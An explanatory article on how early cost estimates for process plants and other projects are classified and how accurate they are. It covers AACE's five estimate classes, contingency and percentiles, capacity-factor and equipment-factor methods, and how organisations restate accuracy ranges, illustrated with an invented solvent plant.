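# The accuracy of early cost estimates: estimate classes, expert judgement and the record of final costs

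## What a cost estimate predicts and how an early one is made

A cost estimate is a prediction of what a project will cost. Companies and governments use estimates to choose between projects, to set budgets and to judge afterwards whether the builders kept to them. They usually want the first estimate long before anyone has designed the project. Early predictions can miss badly, so estimators attach a range to them, such as −30% to +50%, and narrow it as the design becomes more complete. Estimators disagree about what those percentages mean, and final costs often fall outside the range. Much of the vocabulary and evidence comes from the process industries, which turn raw materials into chemicals, fuels and metals.

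### What the figure contains

AACE International, a professional association for cost engineers, defines a cost estimate in its *Cost Engineering Terminology* (2024) as a prediction of the probable cost of a project for a documented scope, at a stated place and time. Scope is the agreed description of what the owner will build. For a chemical plant, it covers the product, the yearly output and the accompanying facilities. If the owner later doubles the output, the original estimate does not predict the cost of the changed project.

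In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND Corporation study of 44 plants, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) counted a design change as a scope change only if the owner freely chose it, such as a larger capacity or a different mix of products. If the engineers find that the chosen metal corrodes and specify a more expensive one, the scope stays the same and the estimate was too low.

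The base estimate is the cost of the defined work before any allowance for risk. The estimator then adds contingency to cover uncertainty within the agreed scope, such as errors and omissions, small price movements and unsettled design details. Contingency usually excludes major scope changes and extraordinary events such as natural disasters. Owners expect to spend it, because experience shows that the uncertain items together add cost, though outsiders often assume that a well-run project will return it. Some owners also hold a management reserve. According to Jenkins, in *Cost Estimation and Risk*, this is money for discretionary purposes outside the defined scope, though it can also cover items within the scope that the company's leaders prefer not to fund as contingency. The base estimate, contingency and any reserve add up to the funded estimate, which the owner uses to make a decision.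 The final cost is what the finished project cost.

Escalation, the change in price levels between the estimate and the spending, needs separate treatment. Merrow and colleagues give the example of a machine priced at $5m. The estimator allows for 10% inflation and enters $5.5m, but by the time of purchase the price has reached $7m. The cause of the $1.5m shortfall lies outside the project. If the engineers had needed a more expensive machine because the first could not do the job, the cause would have been within the project, and the RAND study examined errors of that kind. The cost-risk consultant John Hollmann concedes in *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* that estimators cannot always separate the two cleanly.

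### One plant from idea to start-up

An invented company owns a plant that makes 100,000 tonnes of a solvent a year. The plant cost $100m at today's prices, and the company is considering another with twice the output. The stages below follow the account by Merrow and colleagues, who also recorded how long each stage lasted in their sample. All the cost figures are invented and at constant prices.

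During research and development, which lasted 25 months on average but ranged from nothing to 170, someone produces an estimate of $152m. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, based on little more than the type of plant, its size and its location. Despite the name, it is meant to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten. According to *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011), such an estimate sometimes takes less than an hour. It is used for screening. If the figure looks too high, the designers look for alternatives to whatever drives the cost. Plant owners told the RAND researchers that they distrusted figures from the developers of a process, who were trying to sell it and had seldom built a plant. The owners usually had such estimates reworked before screening.

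Project definition comes next, and averaged 14 months. The company fixes the basic layout, the flows of material and the main equipment, and examines real sites. (Estimators also use "project definition" for the degree to which all this is settled.) This produces a base estimate of $160m and a funded estimate of $180m, which the company uses to decide whether to pay for a full engineering design. Design can cost 10% or more of the price of the whole plant, here about $18m. Merrow and colleagues found that a decision to spend it normally amounts to a decision to build, so the most important commitment rests on an estimate made before the plant has been designed in detail.

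Once engineering is about 30% complete, the company makes a budget estimate, here $188m with contingency. It uses this estimate to recheck the project's economics and to set up the accounts that managers will use to control spending. This is often the last estimate that management formally approves. Some companies prepare one more when the design is nearly finished and suppliers have given firm bids. Construction usually starts before the design is half done and has taken 24 months on average. Design faults that the engineers missed tend to appear during start-up, which follows construction, when the company has already paid for the whole plant. The solvent plant ends up costing $200m.

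Its overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. Final cost exceeded the budget estimate by 6%, the funded estimate at the end of project definition by 11%, and the first screening estimate by 32%. Engineers call a system of approving money at such checkpoints a phase-gate system, and according to Hollmann almost every major owner in the chemical process industries has adopted one since the 1990s. Cost engineers grade the successive estimates in five classes by how fully the project was defined when each was made.

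### Percentiles and the long upper tail

A single figure such as $180m does not show that the plant could cost many other amounts. AACE International's *Communicating Expected Estimate Accuracy* (2021) therefore recommends presenting every estimate as a probability distribution. Suppose that at the end of project definition the company's plant has ten equally likely final costs, in millions of dollars: 150, 160, 168, 174, 180, 188, 200, 214, 240 and 276.

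The plant has a 10% chance of costing $150m or less, so $150m is its P10. Its P50 is $180m, the cost it has a 50% chance of not exceeding, and its P90 is $240m. The range from P10 to P90 is the 80% interval, which should contain the final cost four times in five. Under the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Deterministic contingency estimation*, agencies that seek federal money for a project must give both a P50 and a P90.

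To set the contingency, the company chooses the probability it wants of staying within the fund, finds the cost at that probability in the distribution, and subtracts the base estimate.

| Funded amount | Chance that the final cost stays within it | Contingency on a $160m base estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $160m | 20% | none |
| $180m (P50) | 50% | $20m |
| $200m (P70) | 70% | $40m |
| $240m (P90) | 90% | $80m |

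Hollmann reports that managements commonly choose a value between P50 and P70. He also points out that a larger contingency makes an overrun less likely but doesn't change the distribution of possible costs, so it doesn't make the plant cheaper or its cost more certain.

The ten futures are skewed toward high costs, with the P10 $30m below the P50 and the P90 $60m above it. Their average is $195m, well over the P50, because the one bad future at $276m raises it. A company that funded many such plants at the P50 would stay within budget on about half of them but overspend in total.

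Costs are skewed upward because there is a limit to how much an owner can save, but no similar limit to how much problems can add. Even if the work goes well, the owner must still buy the steel, pumps and labour at close to the market price. But if a reactor fails at start-up, the owner may have to redesign it, rebuild part of the plant and pay a crew to wait. One problem can also cause another, as when a late delivery pushes outdoor work into the winter. Merrow and colleagues observed that the changes engineers make when they discover a problem almost always raise the cost: an extra unit to remove impurities, more expensive materials, or more storage to keep the plant supplied during stoppages.

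Apart from the lopsided shape, the estimate itself may be too low. Merrow and colleagues suspected several causes. Estimators leave out items because nobody can foresee everything a plant will require. They price an imaginary site, which the RAND study nicknamed "Anytown, U.S.A.", and real sites regularly cost more. Where the details are vague, a designer or estimator who wants the project to go ahead can choose the more hopeful of several plausible assumptions without breaking any professional rule.

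Hollmann's published distribution for large projects in the chemical process industries shows both effects. Excluding escalation and major scope changes, final costs ranged from about 10% under the funded budget to about 70% over it, and the median project overran by 21%. The range therefore extended about 49 percentage points above the median and 31 below it.

### Scaling from a plant that already exists

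The $152m for the solvent plant came from the capacity-factor method, the standard way to make an estimate when the size and type of a plant are almost all that anyone knows. It needs one comparison plant and one formula:

C2 = C1 × (Q2 / Q1)^n

Here C1 and Q1 are the cost and capacity of the existing plant, Q2 is the capacity of the new one and C2 is its estimated cost. The exponent n expresses how fast cost grows with size. With n = 1, a plant of twice the size would cost twice as much. In practice n is usually below 1, so larger plants cost less per tonne of output, an economy of scale. This is partly because the steel in a tank grows with its surface area while its capacity grows with its volume, so a tank with double the volume needs only about 59% more surface.

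Estimators have long used 0.6 as the default exponent, hence the name "six-tenths rule". *Factorial Techniques applied in Chemical Plant Cost Estimation*, a Delft master's thesis by van Amsterdam (2018), gives the history. Estimators already knew the rule well when Williams first published it for single pieces of equipment, and Chilton then showed that it also worked for whole plants. Remer and Chai later collected exponents for more than 600 types of plant. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the capacity of a $100m plant raises the estimated cost to 100 × 2^0.6, or $152m.

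The exponent is the first concern. The lecture slides of Seoul National University's *Estimation of Capital Costs* give exponents of 0.60 for methanol plants, 0.45 for chlorine, 0.73 for ethanol and 0.80 for vinyl acetate. Using one of these values rather than another changes the estimate a good deal, and the effect grows with the difference in size between the old and new plants.

| Exponent n | Twice the capacity | Five times the capacity |
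|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $141m | $224m |
| 0.6 | $152m | $263m |
| 0.8 | $174m | $362m |
| 1.0 | $200m | $500m |

An error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the estimate by about 7% when the capacity doubles and by about 17% when it grows fivefold. The exponent hardly matters for a plant only 10% larger than the comparison plant, so finding a comparison plant of nearly the right size helps more than refining the exponent.

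Choosing that plant also takes judgement, because the estimator has to decide whether it used the same process, whether the job was ordinary or unlucky, and what its recorded cost included. A unit that used a neighbouring factory's steam, roads and storage tanks is a poor guide to one on an empty site unless the estimator adds the cost of those facilities. Several companies told Merrow and colleagues that, after an earlier project on a site, they had overestimated how much they knew about it and so severely underestimated the new plant's cost. The recorded figure is a final cost, so it already includes whatever the owner spent on surprises. An estimator who adds a full contingency to the scaled figure may count some of that spending twice, and one who adds nothing assumes that the new plant will have similar problems.

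The estimator then adjusts for changes in price and location. To bring an old cost up to date, the estimator multiplies it by the ratio of a price index's current value to its value when the cost was recorded. The choice of index matters. Van Amsterdam shows that labour and material prices in chemical plant construction have drifted far apart over the decades, so an index weighted towards labour gives a misleading answer for a massive steel vessel. Estimators generally trust average indices for costs up to about ten years old. A location factor adjusts for cost differences between regions. If prices had risen 15% since the $100m plant was built, and the new site were 10% more expensive, the estimate would be $192m instead of $152m, with the same exponent.

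The formula doesn't account for anything the comparison plant lacked, such as a longer pipeline or a water-treatment unit that a new regulation requires. The estimator must think of such items and add them by hand. The formula also leaves out market conditions. The open textbook chapter *Cost Estimation* warns that building several very large projects at the same time could drive up costs and strain the supply of everything they need.

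### Equipment factors, parametric models and analogy

An estimator who has a rough flow sheet and a list of the main equipment can work from the price of that equipment instead. Hans Lang proposed the method in three articles of 1947 and 1948. He multiplied the total delivered price of the major equipment by a single factor to cover everything else, including foundations, piping, buildings and engineering. His factor was 3.10 for plants that handle solids, 3.63 for mixed plants and 4.74 for plants that handle fluids, and he put the difference down mainly to piping. If the solvent plant's equipment came to $34m, the factor for fluids would give $161m and the factor for mixed plants $123m, so the estimate depends heavily on how the estimator classifies the plant.

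Those factors rest on little data. Van Amsterdam notes that Lang had figures for 14 plants, only six of which had been built; the other figures were estimates. Lang put the method's accuracy at 10%, measured against a detailed estimate rather than the final cost. Cran later showed that Lang's own data did not justify the division into solids and fluids. Later writers refined the method. Hand gave each type of equipment its own factor, and Chilton offered ranges from which the estimator picks, such as a contingency of 10–20% for a firm process and 30–50% for a speculative one, but left the estimator to decide when a process counts as firm.

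Parametric models need less information, and the estimator does not have to size any equipment. They estimate the total cost from a few design parameters using one formula, typically a constant multiplied by the number of main processing steps and by corrections for factors such as temperature and pressure. Their weakness is the step count, since a simple pump and a furnace may each count as one step. Van Amsterdam traces these models to a method that Hill published in 1956 with a claimed accuracy of 40% against detailed estimates. Hill's method is now thought to err by anything from −50% to +100%.

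Estimating by analogy is the most general method, and the usual one where no published exponents exist. The estimator takes the cost of a similar past project and adjusts it for the differences. The capacity-factor method is an analogy with a fixed rule for one of those differences, size. *Cost Estimating Methods*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, finds that detailed data on past programmes are hard to get and that estimators tend to be too subjective about the adjustments. Calling a new component 20% more complex without being able to explain why is not an acceptable reason for adding 20%, whereas somebody else can check a claim that the component will weigh 20% more or process 20% more data.

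### Why finer arithmetic does not help early

Late in a project, estimators price the plant piece by piece, down to each valve and metre of pipe. They cannot do this early on because the list of pieces does not exist yet. An estimator who invented one would get a precise price, but probably for a different plant from the one the company eventually builds.

Adding up many small items makes an estimate look more accurate than it is. Suppose an estimate has a hundred equal lines, each with an independent error of about 20%. The errors largely cancel, and the total is uncertain by only about 2%. But if the designers later find that the plant needs its own cooling system, worth 8% of the cost, the estimate will have missed it however carefully the hundred lines were priced, because none of them covered it. An error that affects every line, such as a wrong capacity or a hypothetical site, does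 not cancel either. Hollmann notes that the ±10% range companies often quote when they approve a project typically reflects the team's confidence that it has measured and priced the given scope, on the assumption that the scope will hold and nothing will go wrong.

Van Amsterdam's own experiment gave a similar result. He applied six equipment-factor methods to twelve cases with reference values for the construction cost. Success depended more on the case than on the method, and a method's price data mattered more than its factors.

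Making an early estimate more accurate requires learning more about the project, which costs money. According to figures gathered by van Amsterdam, who advises treating them with caution, a rough estimate for a $15m project costs 0.05–0.2% of the project total, or $7,500 to $30,000. The most careful kind costs 1–2%, or up to $300,000, mostly for engineers' time. Spending that much at the idea stage is seldom worthwhile, because the owner may still change much of the scope and does not need a close figure to decide whether to keep studying the plant.

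## Estimate classes and their published accuracy ranges

The owner of the invented solvent plant had seen estimates of $152m, $180m and $188m by the time engineering was 30% complete, each made when more of the plant was settled. AACE International grades such estimates from Class 5, when almost nothing is settled, to Class 1, when the design is practically finished. Its general rules are in document 17R-97. The engineering firm HDR used these rules to plan how to price changes to a Missouri motorway, and its *Future64 Cost Estimating Technical Memorandum* (2022) includes a full copy of them. A companion AACE document, 18R-97, applies the rules to process plants and adds accuracy ranges. AACE offers both documents as guidelines and lets companies classify estimates in their own way.

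### How an estimate gets its class

An estimate's class depends on how complete certain design documents were when the estimator used them. For a process plant, three kinds of drawing count most. Under Christensen and Dysert's 18R-97 scheme, an estimate is Class 5 if the key parties have agreed a block flow diagram, which shows the plant as a few boxes joined by arrows. It is Class 4 if engineers have issued for design the process flow diagrams, which show the main equipment and what flows between the pieces. It is Class 3 if they have also issued the piping and instrumentation diagrams, which add the pipes, valves and controls.

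The full checklist has 26 items and gives the state each should have reached at each class. The project's location, for example, may be general at Class 5 and approximate at Class 4 but must be specific by Class 3, so a Class 4 estimate can be made before a site has been chosen.

AACE International's *Guide to Cost Estimate Classification Systems* (2022) treats each class as a threshold, so there is no Class 3.5. If a key document lags, the estimate stays in the lower class however far the rest of the design has advanced. If only minor documents lag, the estimator may call the estimate "Class 3 with exceptions" and list the exceptions. Parts of one project can also differ in class. If a solvent unit has reached Class 3 but its steam and power supply is still at Class 4, approving the unit alone may be unwise, because later changes to the supply could force changes to the unit.

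AACE also gives each class a percentage of full project definition, but only as a rough indication. HDR classed its motorway estimates as Class 4 because it expected the design to be 5% complete, which is within the Class 4 band of 1% to 15%. AACE advises against choosing a class this way, because the percentage does not show whether engineers have finished the important documents or produced them in the right order. Engineers copying an existing plant may only need to mark up the old piping diagrams, so they reach Class 3 after a small part of the total engineering work. A new process needs much more work to reach Class 3.

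An estimate's class depends on the design documents behind it, not on the estimating method. An estimator who prices thousands of separate items from a block flow diagram still produces a Class 5 estimate. Conversely, when a plant repeats an earlier design, software can produce Class 3 documents and an estimate from a few basic inputs. An owner who orders "a Class 3 estimate" from a contractor specifies only which documents the contractor must work from, and has to set any requirements for the quality of the estimating separately.

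The effort needed to prepare an estimate usually rises from Class 5 to Class 1. As an illustration, 17R-97 puts the cheapest estimate at 0.005% of project cost and the most expensive at 0.5%. On a $180m plant that would be $9,000 and $900,000, excluding the cost of producing the design documents.

### The five classes for process plants

The table gives the 18R-97 scheme as Christensen and Dysert published it in 2011. The latest revision is AACE International's *18R-97* (2020).

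| Class | Key document and its state | Share of full definition | Typical use | Typical method | Low limit | High limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Block flow diagram agreed | 0–2% | Screening of ideas | Capacity factor, parametric model, analogy or judgement | −20% to −50% | +30% to +100% |
| 4 | Process flow diagrams issued for design | 1–15% | Feasibility study | Equipment factors or parametric model | −15% to −30% | +20% to +50% |
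| 3 | Piping and instrumentation diagrams issued for design | 10–40% | Budget approval or cost control | Unit prices for whole assemblies | −10% to −20% | +10% to +30% |
| 2 | All specifications and datasheets complete | 30–75% | Cost control or bid | Detailed unit prices, with assumed quantities where the design has gaps | −5% to −15% | +5% to +20% |
| 1 | All listed documents complete | 65–100% | Check on a bid, or a bid | Detailed unit prices and measured quantities | −3% to −10% | +3% to +15% |

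The solvent plant's $152m figure was a Class 5 estimate. The $180m figure at the end of project definition would probably be Class 4, and the $188m budget estimate Class 3 if the piping diagrams were ready. Estimators rarely prepare a Class 1 estimate for a whole project, but they do so for parts of one to check a contractor's price or settle a dispute.

The classes are meant to match the checkpoints at which owners release money. At Class 5 an owner should pay only for the next round of project definition. AACE considers a Class 3 estimate enough for most prudent decision-makers to commit the full cost, but practice varies. Oil companies may commit at Class 4 because they have to sign development agreements. Governments often wait for tenders, at Class 2. The owner of the solvent plant in effect committed at Class 4 by paying for the full design.

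### A range of ranges

The two right-hand columns show how the low and high limits of accuracy ranges vary across projects, which AACE calls a range of ranges. Each estimate has its own range, with one low limit and one high limit. For Class 5 estimates, the low limits run from −20% to −50% and the high limits from +30% to +100%. The +30% to +100% does not mean that any one plant is likely to overrun by at least 30%.

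If the solvent plant copies one the owner has already built, and the cost records are good, the range might be −20% to +30%, or $122m to $198m on the $152m estimate. If the process is new, the range might be −50% to +100%, or $76m to $304m. The final cost of $200m is just above the narrow range and well inside the wide one. The table lists low and high limits separately, so a project with little to save and a lot that could go wrong could combine −20% with +100%.

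To choose between such ranges, the estimator has to analyse the risks of the particular project. Early on, the main ones are usually systemic risks, which come from lasting features of a project or its owner. They include incomplete project definition, unfamiliar technology, complexity, a remote site, poor cost data from past projects and an inexperienced estimator. 17R-97 emphasises the technology and the cost data. It also warns that a complete set of documents can mislead if they are based on assumptions about unproven technology. Later, risks specific to the project, such as an event that might delay it, matter more.

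The accuracy ranges of the classes overlap. The narrowest Class 5 range in the table, −20% to +30%, is also the widest Class 3 range. Christensen and Dysert give the example of a repeat plant with a good cost history, whose Class 5 estimate may be as accurate as a Class 3 estimate for a plant with new technology. So a project with a better class of estimate than another does not necessarily have a more certain cost. It makes more sense to compare classes within a single project, where the range should narrow as the project is better defined.

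The general document covers every industry, so its table gives multiples instead of percentages. The Class 1 range counts as 1, and a Class 5 range is 4 to 20 times as wide. If Class 1 in some industry means −5% to +10%, a multiple of 10 gives −50% to +100%. The process-plant figures fit this scheme, since their Class 5 limits are 5 to 10 times the matching Class 1 limits. But with the same −5% to +10% range, the scheme fails at a multiple of 20, because the lower limit becomes −100%, which implies a final cost of zero.

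### What the percentages assume

Christensen and Dysert measure the percentages from the estimate including contingency, which is typically enough to bring it to the P50. The range should then contain the final cost with about 80% confidence. For the solvent plant, the P10 of $150m is 17% below the P50 of $180m and the P90 of $240m is 33% above it, so the accuracy range is −17% to +33%, which fits the published spreads for Class 4. Measured from the base estimate of $160m, the range would be −6% to +50%.

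The percentages also apply only to the given scope. AACE's 2012 version for buildings gives the example of an estimate based on average US costs for a building the owner later decides to put up in New York City. If nobody updates the estimate, the final cost can fall far outside the range, which was never meant to cover that change.

Estimates for plans that reach decades ahead raise the same difficulty, because their scope is almost certain to change. If the owner will update the estimate regularly, AACE calls it Class 5 and applies the range to the current scope. Otherwise, AACE recommends giving no range and either leaving the estimate unclassified or, if company procedures require a number, calling it "Class 10".

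The third assumption is that the project has no extreme risks, and AACE has become more cautious about it. In 2011 Christensen and Dysert expected an estimate's range to fall within the published spreads unless the risks were extreme. In its 2022 guide, AACE warns against using the figures as absolute measures or targets. For very complex projects or owners with weak project systems, it says, it is not uncommon for the high limit to be more than twice the published value. At Class 3 that would mean more than +60% instead of +30%. The range for a large, novel plant can therefore extend beyond the table's highest figures, although the owners of such plants probably have the most need of a reliable upper limit.

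The figures also hold only for honest estimates. If managers press for a number they have already chosen, neither the estimate nor its range means much. AACE cites extensive empirical research for some industries, especially process plants, but the documents and ranges for less studied industries rest more on consensus among reviewers.

### From four types to five classes

AACE's Estimating Methods Committee published the association's first guideline in 1958. It proposed four types of estimate (order of magnitude, preliminary, definitive and detailed) and described the purpose, accuracy, available information and methods of each. The guideline already included the central idea that the accuracy range narrows as the scope becomes better defined. Later guidance for the process industries was widely accepted, and a simplified version became an American national standard in 1972.

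Each type of estimate in these older schemes had one fixed range, such as the familiar −30% to +50% for an order-of-magnitude estimate. A fixed range is easy to remember, and an estimator can state it without analysing the project.

In the 1980s researchers studied how project definition related to cost growth and delay, as Merrow and colleagues had done for pioneer plants. Owners responded by adopting phase-gate systems, which the process industries commonly called front-end loading by the 1990s. The most common version had five phases, and AACE wrote 17R-97 and 18R-97 in 1997 to match them.

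AACE International says it replaced the class names with numbers because a name such as "definitive" wrongly implied a particular use, accuracy or method. A contractor's bid and an owner's budget, for example, may be estimates of the same class. AACE says it replaced the fixed accuracy ranges with ones whose low and high ends are themselves ranges, because accuracy depends on more than how well the project is defined. An estimate for a plant with new technology will be much less accurate than one made at the same stage for a copy of an existing plant. The new documents also specified, industry by industry, what information the estimator should have.

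AACE chose five classes partly because companies commonly used between three and five, and it reasoned that a company with fewer than five could merge classes more easily than it could split them. The numbers count down because successive estimates lead to a final one that closes the process, though AACE admits that the order is arbitrary.

By 2022 there were 12 versions for particular industries, from mining to nuclear power. AACE International has since added two more. *New Recommended Practice 139R-25* (2026) covers the decommissioning of offshore oil and gas installations, and *New Recommended Practice* (2026) covers tunnelling.

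AACE still holds that nobody can quote absolute accuracy ranges without analysing a project's risks. For this reason, the diagram in its 2022 guide that shows accuracy improving as a project becomes better defined has no numbers on its axes. AACE also complains in the guide that fixed ranges remain in use.

### Buildings, and Canada's lettered classes

The technical standards body ASTM International has its own five-class system, E2516. The active edition (ASTM International, 2024) also classifies estimates mainly by project definition. The system mostly follows AACE's documents, and the province of Alberta uses it for public buildings.

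*Classes of Construction Cost Estimates* (Alberta Infrastructure, 2025) gives narrower ranges than those for process plants. At Class 5 the low limits run from −20% to −30% and the high limits from +30% to +50%. At Class 3 the low limits run from −5% to −15% and the high limits from +10% to +20%. The narrowest Class 5 range, −20% to +30%, is the same as for process plants, so at Class 5 only the wider ranges differ. One likely reason is the choice of projects. AACE's building version, which has the same Class 5 and Class 3 figures, covers repeatable work such as houses, offices and hotels. It excludes one-of-a-kind buildings such as concert halls, stadiums and laboratories, which would presumably have the widest ranges.

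Canada's federal procurement department uses four lettered classes, from Class D for the least complete design to Class A for the most complete. The federal Contaminated Sites Program compared these with AACE's classes in a table that accompanies a tender copy of Christensen and Dysert. The table gives each class a single fixed range: −15% to +30% for both Class D and Class C, −10% to +20% for Class B and −5% to +10% for Class A. The range does not narrow from Class D to Class C, although project definition rises from 1–5% to 5–15%. Class B covers 20–35% definition and Class A covers 95–100%, so the table has no class for projects between 35% and 95% defined.

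The meaning of the letters varies between institutions. Carleton University in Ottawa puts an estimate in Class B when the drawings and specifications are 99% complete, whereas a Class B estimate in the federal table could rest on a design that is about a quarter done. The university puts an estimate in Class A only after it has received the bids and awarded the contract.

The Canadian government has moved towards judging estimates for its own spending approvals by how they were made. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Assessing Cost Estimates* (2025) has three classes. The probability of significant change is high for a rough order of magnitude estimate, medium for an indicative estimate and lower for a substantive estimate. Assessors classify an estimate by checking whether it followed the proper process, was complete, was based on evidence, accounted for risk, and was validated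 and documented.

AACE would not assign Class 3 to an estimate if one key document was missing. The Canadian assessors instead weigh the answers together, giving most weight to coverage, evidence and risk, and use professional judgement where the answers suggest different classes. In the Canadian scheme, an estimate not rigorous enough for the lowest class, rough order of magnitude, is called "preliminary". Expert opinion can support much of a rough estimate but little or none of a substantive one.

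The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cost Estimating Guide* (2018), for example, borrows AACE's classes directly in an appendix, though the guide is not mandatory.

### How users restate the ranges

Organisations that adopt AACE's system often want a simpler table. *Cost Estimation*, a one-page sheet from Western Power, an electricity network company in Western Australia, gives two ranges for each class, labelled L and H. The City of Winnipeg's *Cost Estimate Classification*, part of a 2026 tender, gives one range per class. Alberta Infrastructure prints the full spreads for buildings but also states a single range in its description of each class.

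| Class | Western Power, "L" | Western Power, "H" | Winnipeg | Alberta (buildings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −50% to +100% | −20% to +50% | −50% to +100% | −30% to +50% |
| 4 | −30% to +50% | −15% to +20% | −30% to +60% | −20% to +30% |
| 3 | −20% to +30% | −10% to +10% | −20% to +30% | −15% to +20% |
| 2 | −15% to +20% | −5% to +5% | −15% to +20% | −10% to +15% |
| 1 | −10% to +15% | −3% to +3% | −10% to +15% | −5% to +10% |

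In AACE's table, L is the range of low limits and H is the range of high limits. Western Power uses the same letters differently. Its L row pairs the two outermost limits, which gives the widest range, and its H row pairs the two innermost, which gives the narrowest. These pairs are reasonable, and Christensen and Dysert also describe Class 5 as having a widest range of −50% to +100% and a narrowest of −20% to +30%, but the labels are confusing. Someone who knows AACE's meaning would read "L: +100% to −50%" as a set of low limits, and someone who doesn't could think the two rows show low and high estimates, or low and high accuracy.

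Western Power's narrowest Class 5 range also differs from the process-plant table, with an upper limit of +50% where 18R-97 has +30%. The other 19 limits match. The sheet cites AACE's version for power lines, so the +50% may come from there, or it may be a copying error. The H row for Class 3 gives the ±10% that companies like to quote when they approve a project, but on AACE's terms only the most predictable Class 3 projects would qualify for that range.

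Winnipeg's table gives only the outermost limits. They match the 2011 process-plant figures except at Class 4, where the city has +60% instead of +50%. The city lists five AACE documents as its basis, including those for pipelines and for roads and rail, and one of these may contain the +60% figure. Because each class has a single range, a routine water main and an untried treatment process both get −50% to +100% at Class 5. That may suit the treatment process but is probably far too wide for the water main.

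Alberta has the same problem in a milder form. Under its guidance, the range "should always be determined through risk analysis" of the specific project and never fixed beforehand, but anyone in a hurry can copy the single range from the class description. For Class 5, which the province also calls an "Order of Magnitude Estimate", that range is −30% to +50%. This pairs the old name with the old fixed range again, although Alberta took the numbers from the outer limits of a range of ranges.

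The Contaminated Sites Program's table repeats AACE's Class 5 ranges under a heading that describes them as the estimate's accuracy "or appropriate contingency". This is a mistake, because AACE measures its ranges from an estimate that already includes contingency. An estimator who added another 30% to 100% would count the same uncertainty twice, and the funding could reach or exceed the project's own high limit.

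## What a plus-or-minus range must state

Suppose a manager at the solvent company reads that the $180m estimate is "accurate to ±30%". If the 30% is a share of the estimate, the range is $126m to $234m, but it could be a share of the final cost instead. The manager also doesn't know how likely the final cost is to fall within the range, whether the $180m includes contingency, or whether the range allows for inflation, a failed reactor or a change of site. AACE International wrote its 2021 guideline *Communicating Expected Estimate Accuracy* partly because percentages so often come without this information. The guideline adds that rule-of-thumb percentages often fail to reflect the real risk.

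### The reference figure

The plus and minus percentages in a range depend on which figure the company treats as "the estimate". AACE illustrates this with an example whose figures can be read as millions of dollars. The base estimate is $88.5m, the P50 is $93m and the P70 is $96m. The 90% interval, which should contain the final cost nine times in ten, runs from $85m to $103m.

| Starting figure | Contingency included | Distance to $85m | Distance to $103m |
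|---|---|---|---|
| Base estimate, $88.5m | none | −4.0% | +16.4% |
| P50, $93m | $4.5m | −8.6% | +10.8% |
| P70, $96m | $7.5m | −11.5% | +7.3% |

All three rows describe the same project and the same $18m interval, and adding contingency changes only the percentages. A manager who saw +16% for one project and +7% for another would probably think the second one safer, even though the only difference might be that its owner had set aside $7.5m.

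The choice of starting figure can also hide how lopsided a range is. For a simple, large gas and liquids plant with no new technology and a Class 4 estimate, Hollmann's shortcut is to add an average contingency of 10% to the base estimate and set the P10 at 5% below the base and the P90 at 30% above it. On a $100m base, the range is $95m to $130m. Measured from the funded $110m, which is the base plus contingency, the same range is −14% to +18%, which looks almost symmetrical.

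Saying that an estimate "includes contingency" can be ambiguous, because the word has several meanings. *A Review of Management Reserves in U.S. Government Construction Cost Estimation* (Rothwell, 2026) reproduces an AACE table that translates between industry and US government contracting. In industry, "contingency" is the contractor's allowance for cost risk and "management reserve" is the owner's, while government contracts swap the two terms. One office of the Department of Energy uses them as synonyms.

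The funded figure can also be at different percentiles. AACE usually assumes a P50 for its class ranges, but the Department of Energy's guidance is to fund projects at 70% to 90% confidence. Rothwell quotes the department's 2025 figures for a naval reactor facility in Idaho, which had an approved range of $1.63bn to $5bn and a point estimate of $3.23bn. The department put its confidence in the point estimate at about 80%, which means it thought the final cost four times as likely to fall below that figure as above it. Yet the figure is near the middle of the range, which runs from about 50% below it to 55% above. The quoted passage gives no probability for the range.

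### The probability

The same percentages can describe very different amounts of risk. Suppose a project's possible final costs follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, centred on the estimate. The standard deviation measures the curve's spread and is roughly the typical distance between an outcome and the average.

If the final cost has an 80% chance of being within ±10% of the estimate, it has a 10% chance of lying beyond each end. On a normal distribution, 10% of outcomes lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so one standard deviation is 10 / 1.28, or about 7.8% of the estimate. The same ±10% range with a different probability would give a different standard deviation.

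| Chance that the final cost is within ±10% | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance of an overrun above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.8% | ±19% | 9% |
| 68% | 10% | ±13% | 2% |
| 80% | 7.8% | ±10% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 6.1% | ±8% | 0.05% |

If an estimator gives ±10% as a 50% interval and a manager reads it as a 90% interval, the manager will underestimate the chance of an overrun of 20% or more by a factor of over 100, assuming errors are normally distributed around the estimate.

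Real cost distributions are rarely symmetrical. Analysts often simulate a project thousands of times, drawing the cost of each item at random from its own distribution and adding up the total. According to GAO's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, the totals tend to follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, because many of the items are skewed towards high costs. In a lognormal distribution, the final cost is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it, and the same holds for any other factor. The shape hardly matters for a range as narrow as ±10%. If that range is an 80% interval, the standard deviation is about 7.8% whether the distribution is normal or lognormal. The shape matters a great deal for the widest Class 5 range, −50% to +100%. If that is an 80% interval around the median of a lognormal distribution, the average final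 cost is about 16% above the median.

Rothwell (2005), in *Cost Contingency as the Standard Deviation of the Cost Estimate*, used this kind of conversion to compare the accuracy ranges and contingencies recommended by AACE and the Electric Power Research Institute. He found them consistent with a contingency equal to one standard deviation. Under that rule, an estimate with an 80% chance of being within ±10% should carry a contingency of about 8%.

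The rule's meaning depends on where the base estimate lies. If it lies at the centre of a normal distribution, adding one standard deviation brings the fund to the P84, far above the P50 that AACE's ranges assume. If the contingency brings the fund up to the P50, the base estimate is one standard deviation below it and has only a 16% chance of being enough. The ten possible costs of the solvent plant have a standard deviation of about $37m. A contingency of that size on the $160m base would give a 60% chance of staying within the fund, whereas reaching the P50 requires only $20m.

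Rothwell's result concerns what guidelines recommend, but real projects may need something different. *Statistical characteristics of cost contingency in water infrastructure projects* examined 228 similar Australian projects. Their contingencies averaged 8.46%, but covering the final costs would have taken an average of 13.58%. Contingencies that don't cover the average growth in cost are a poor guide to how widely costs vary.

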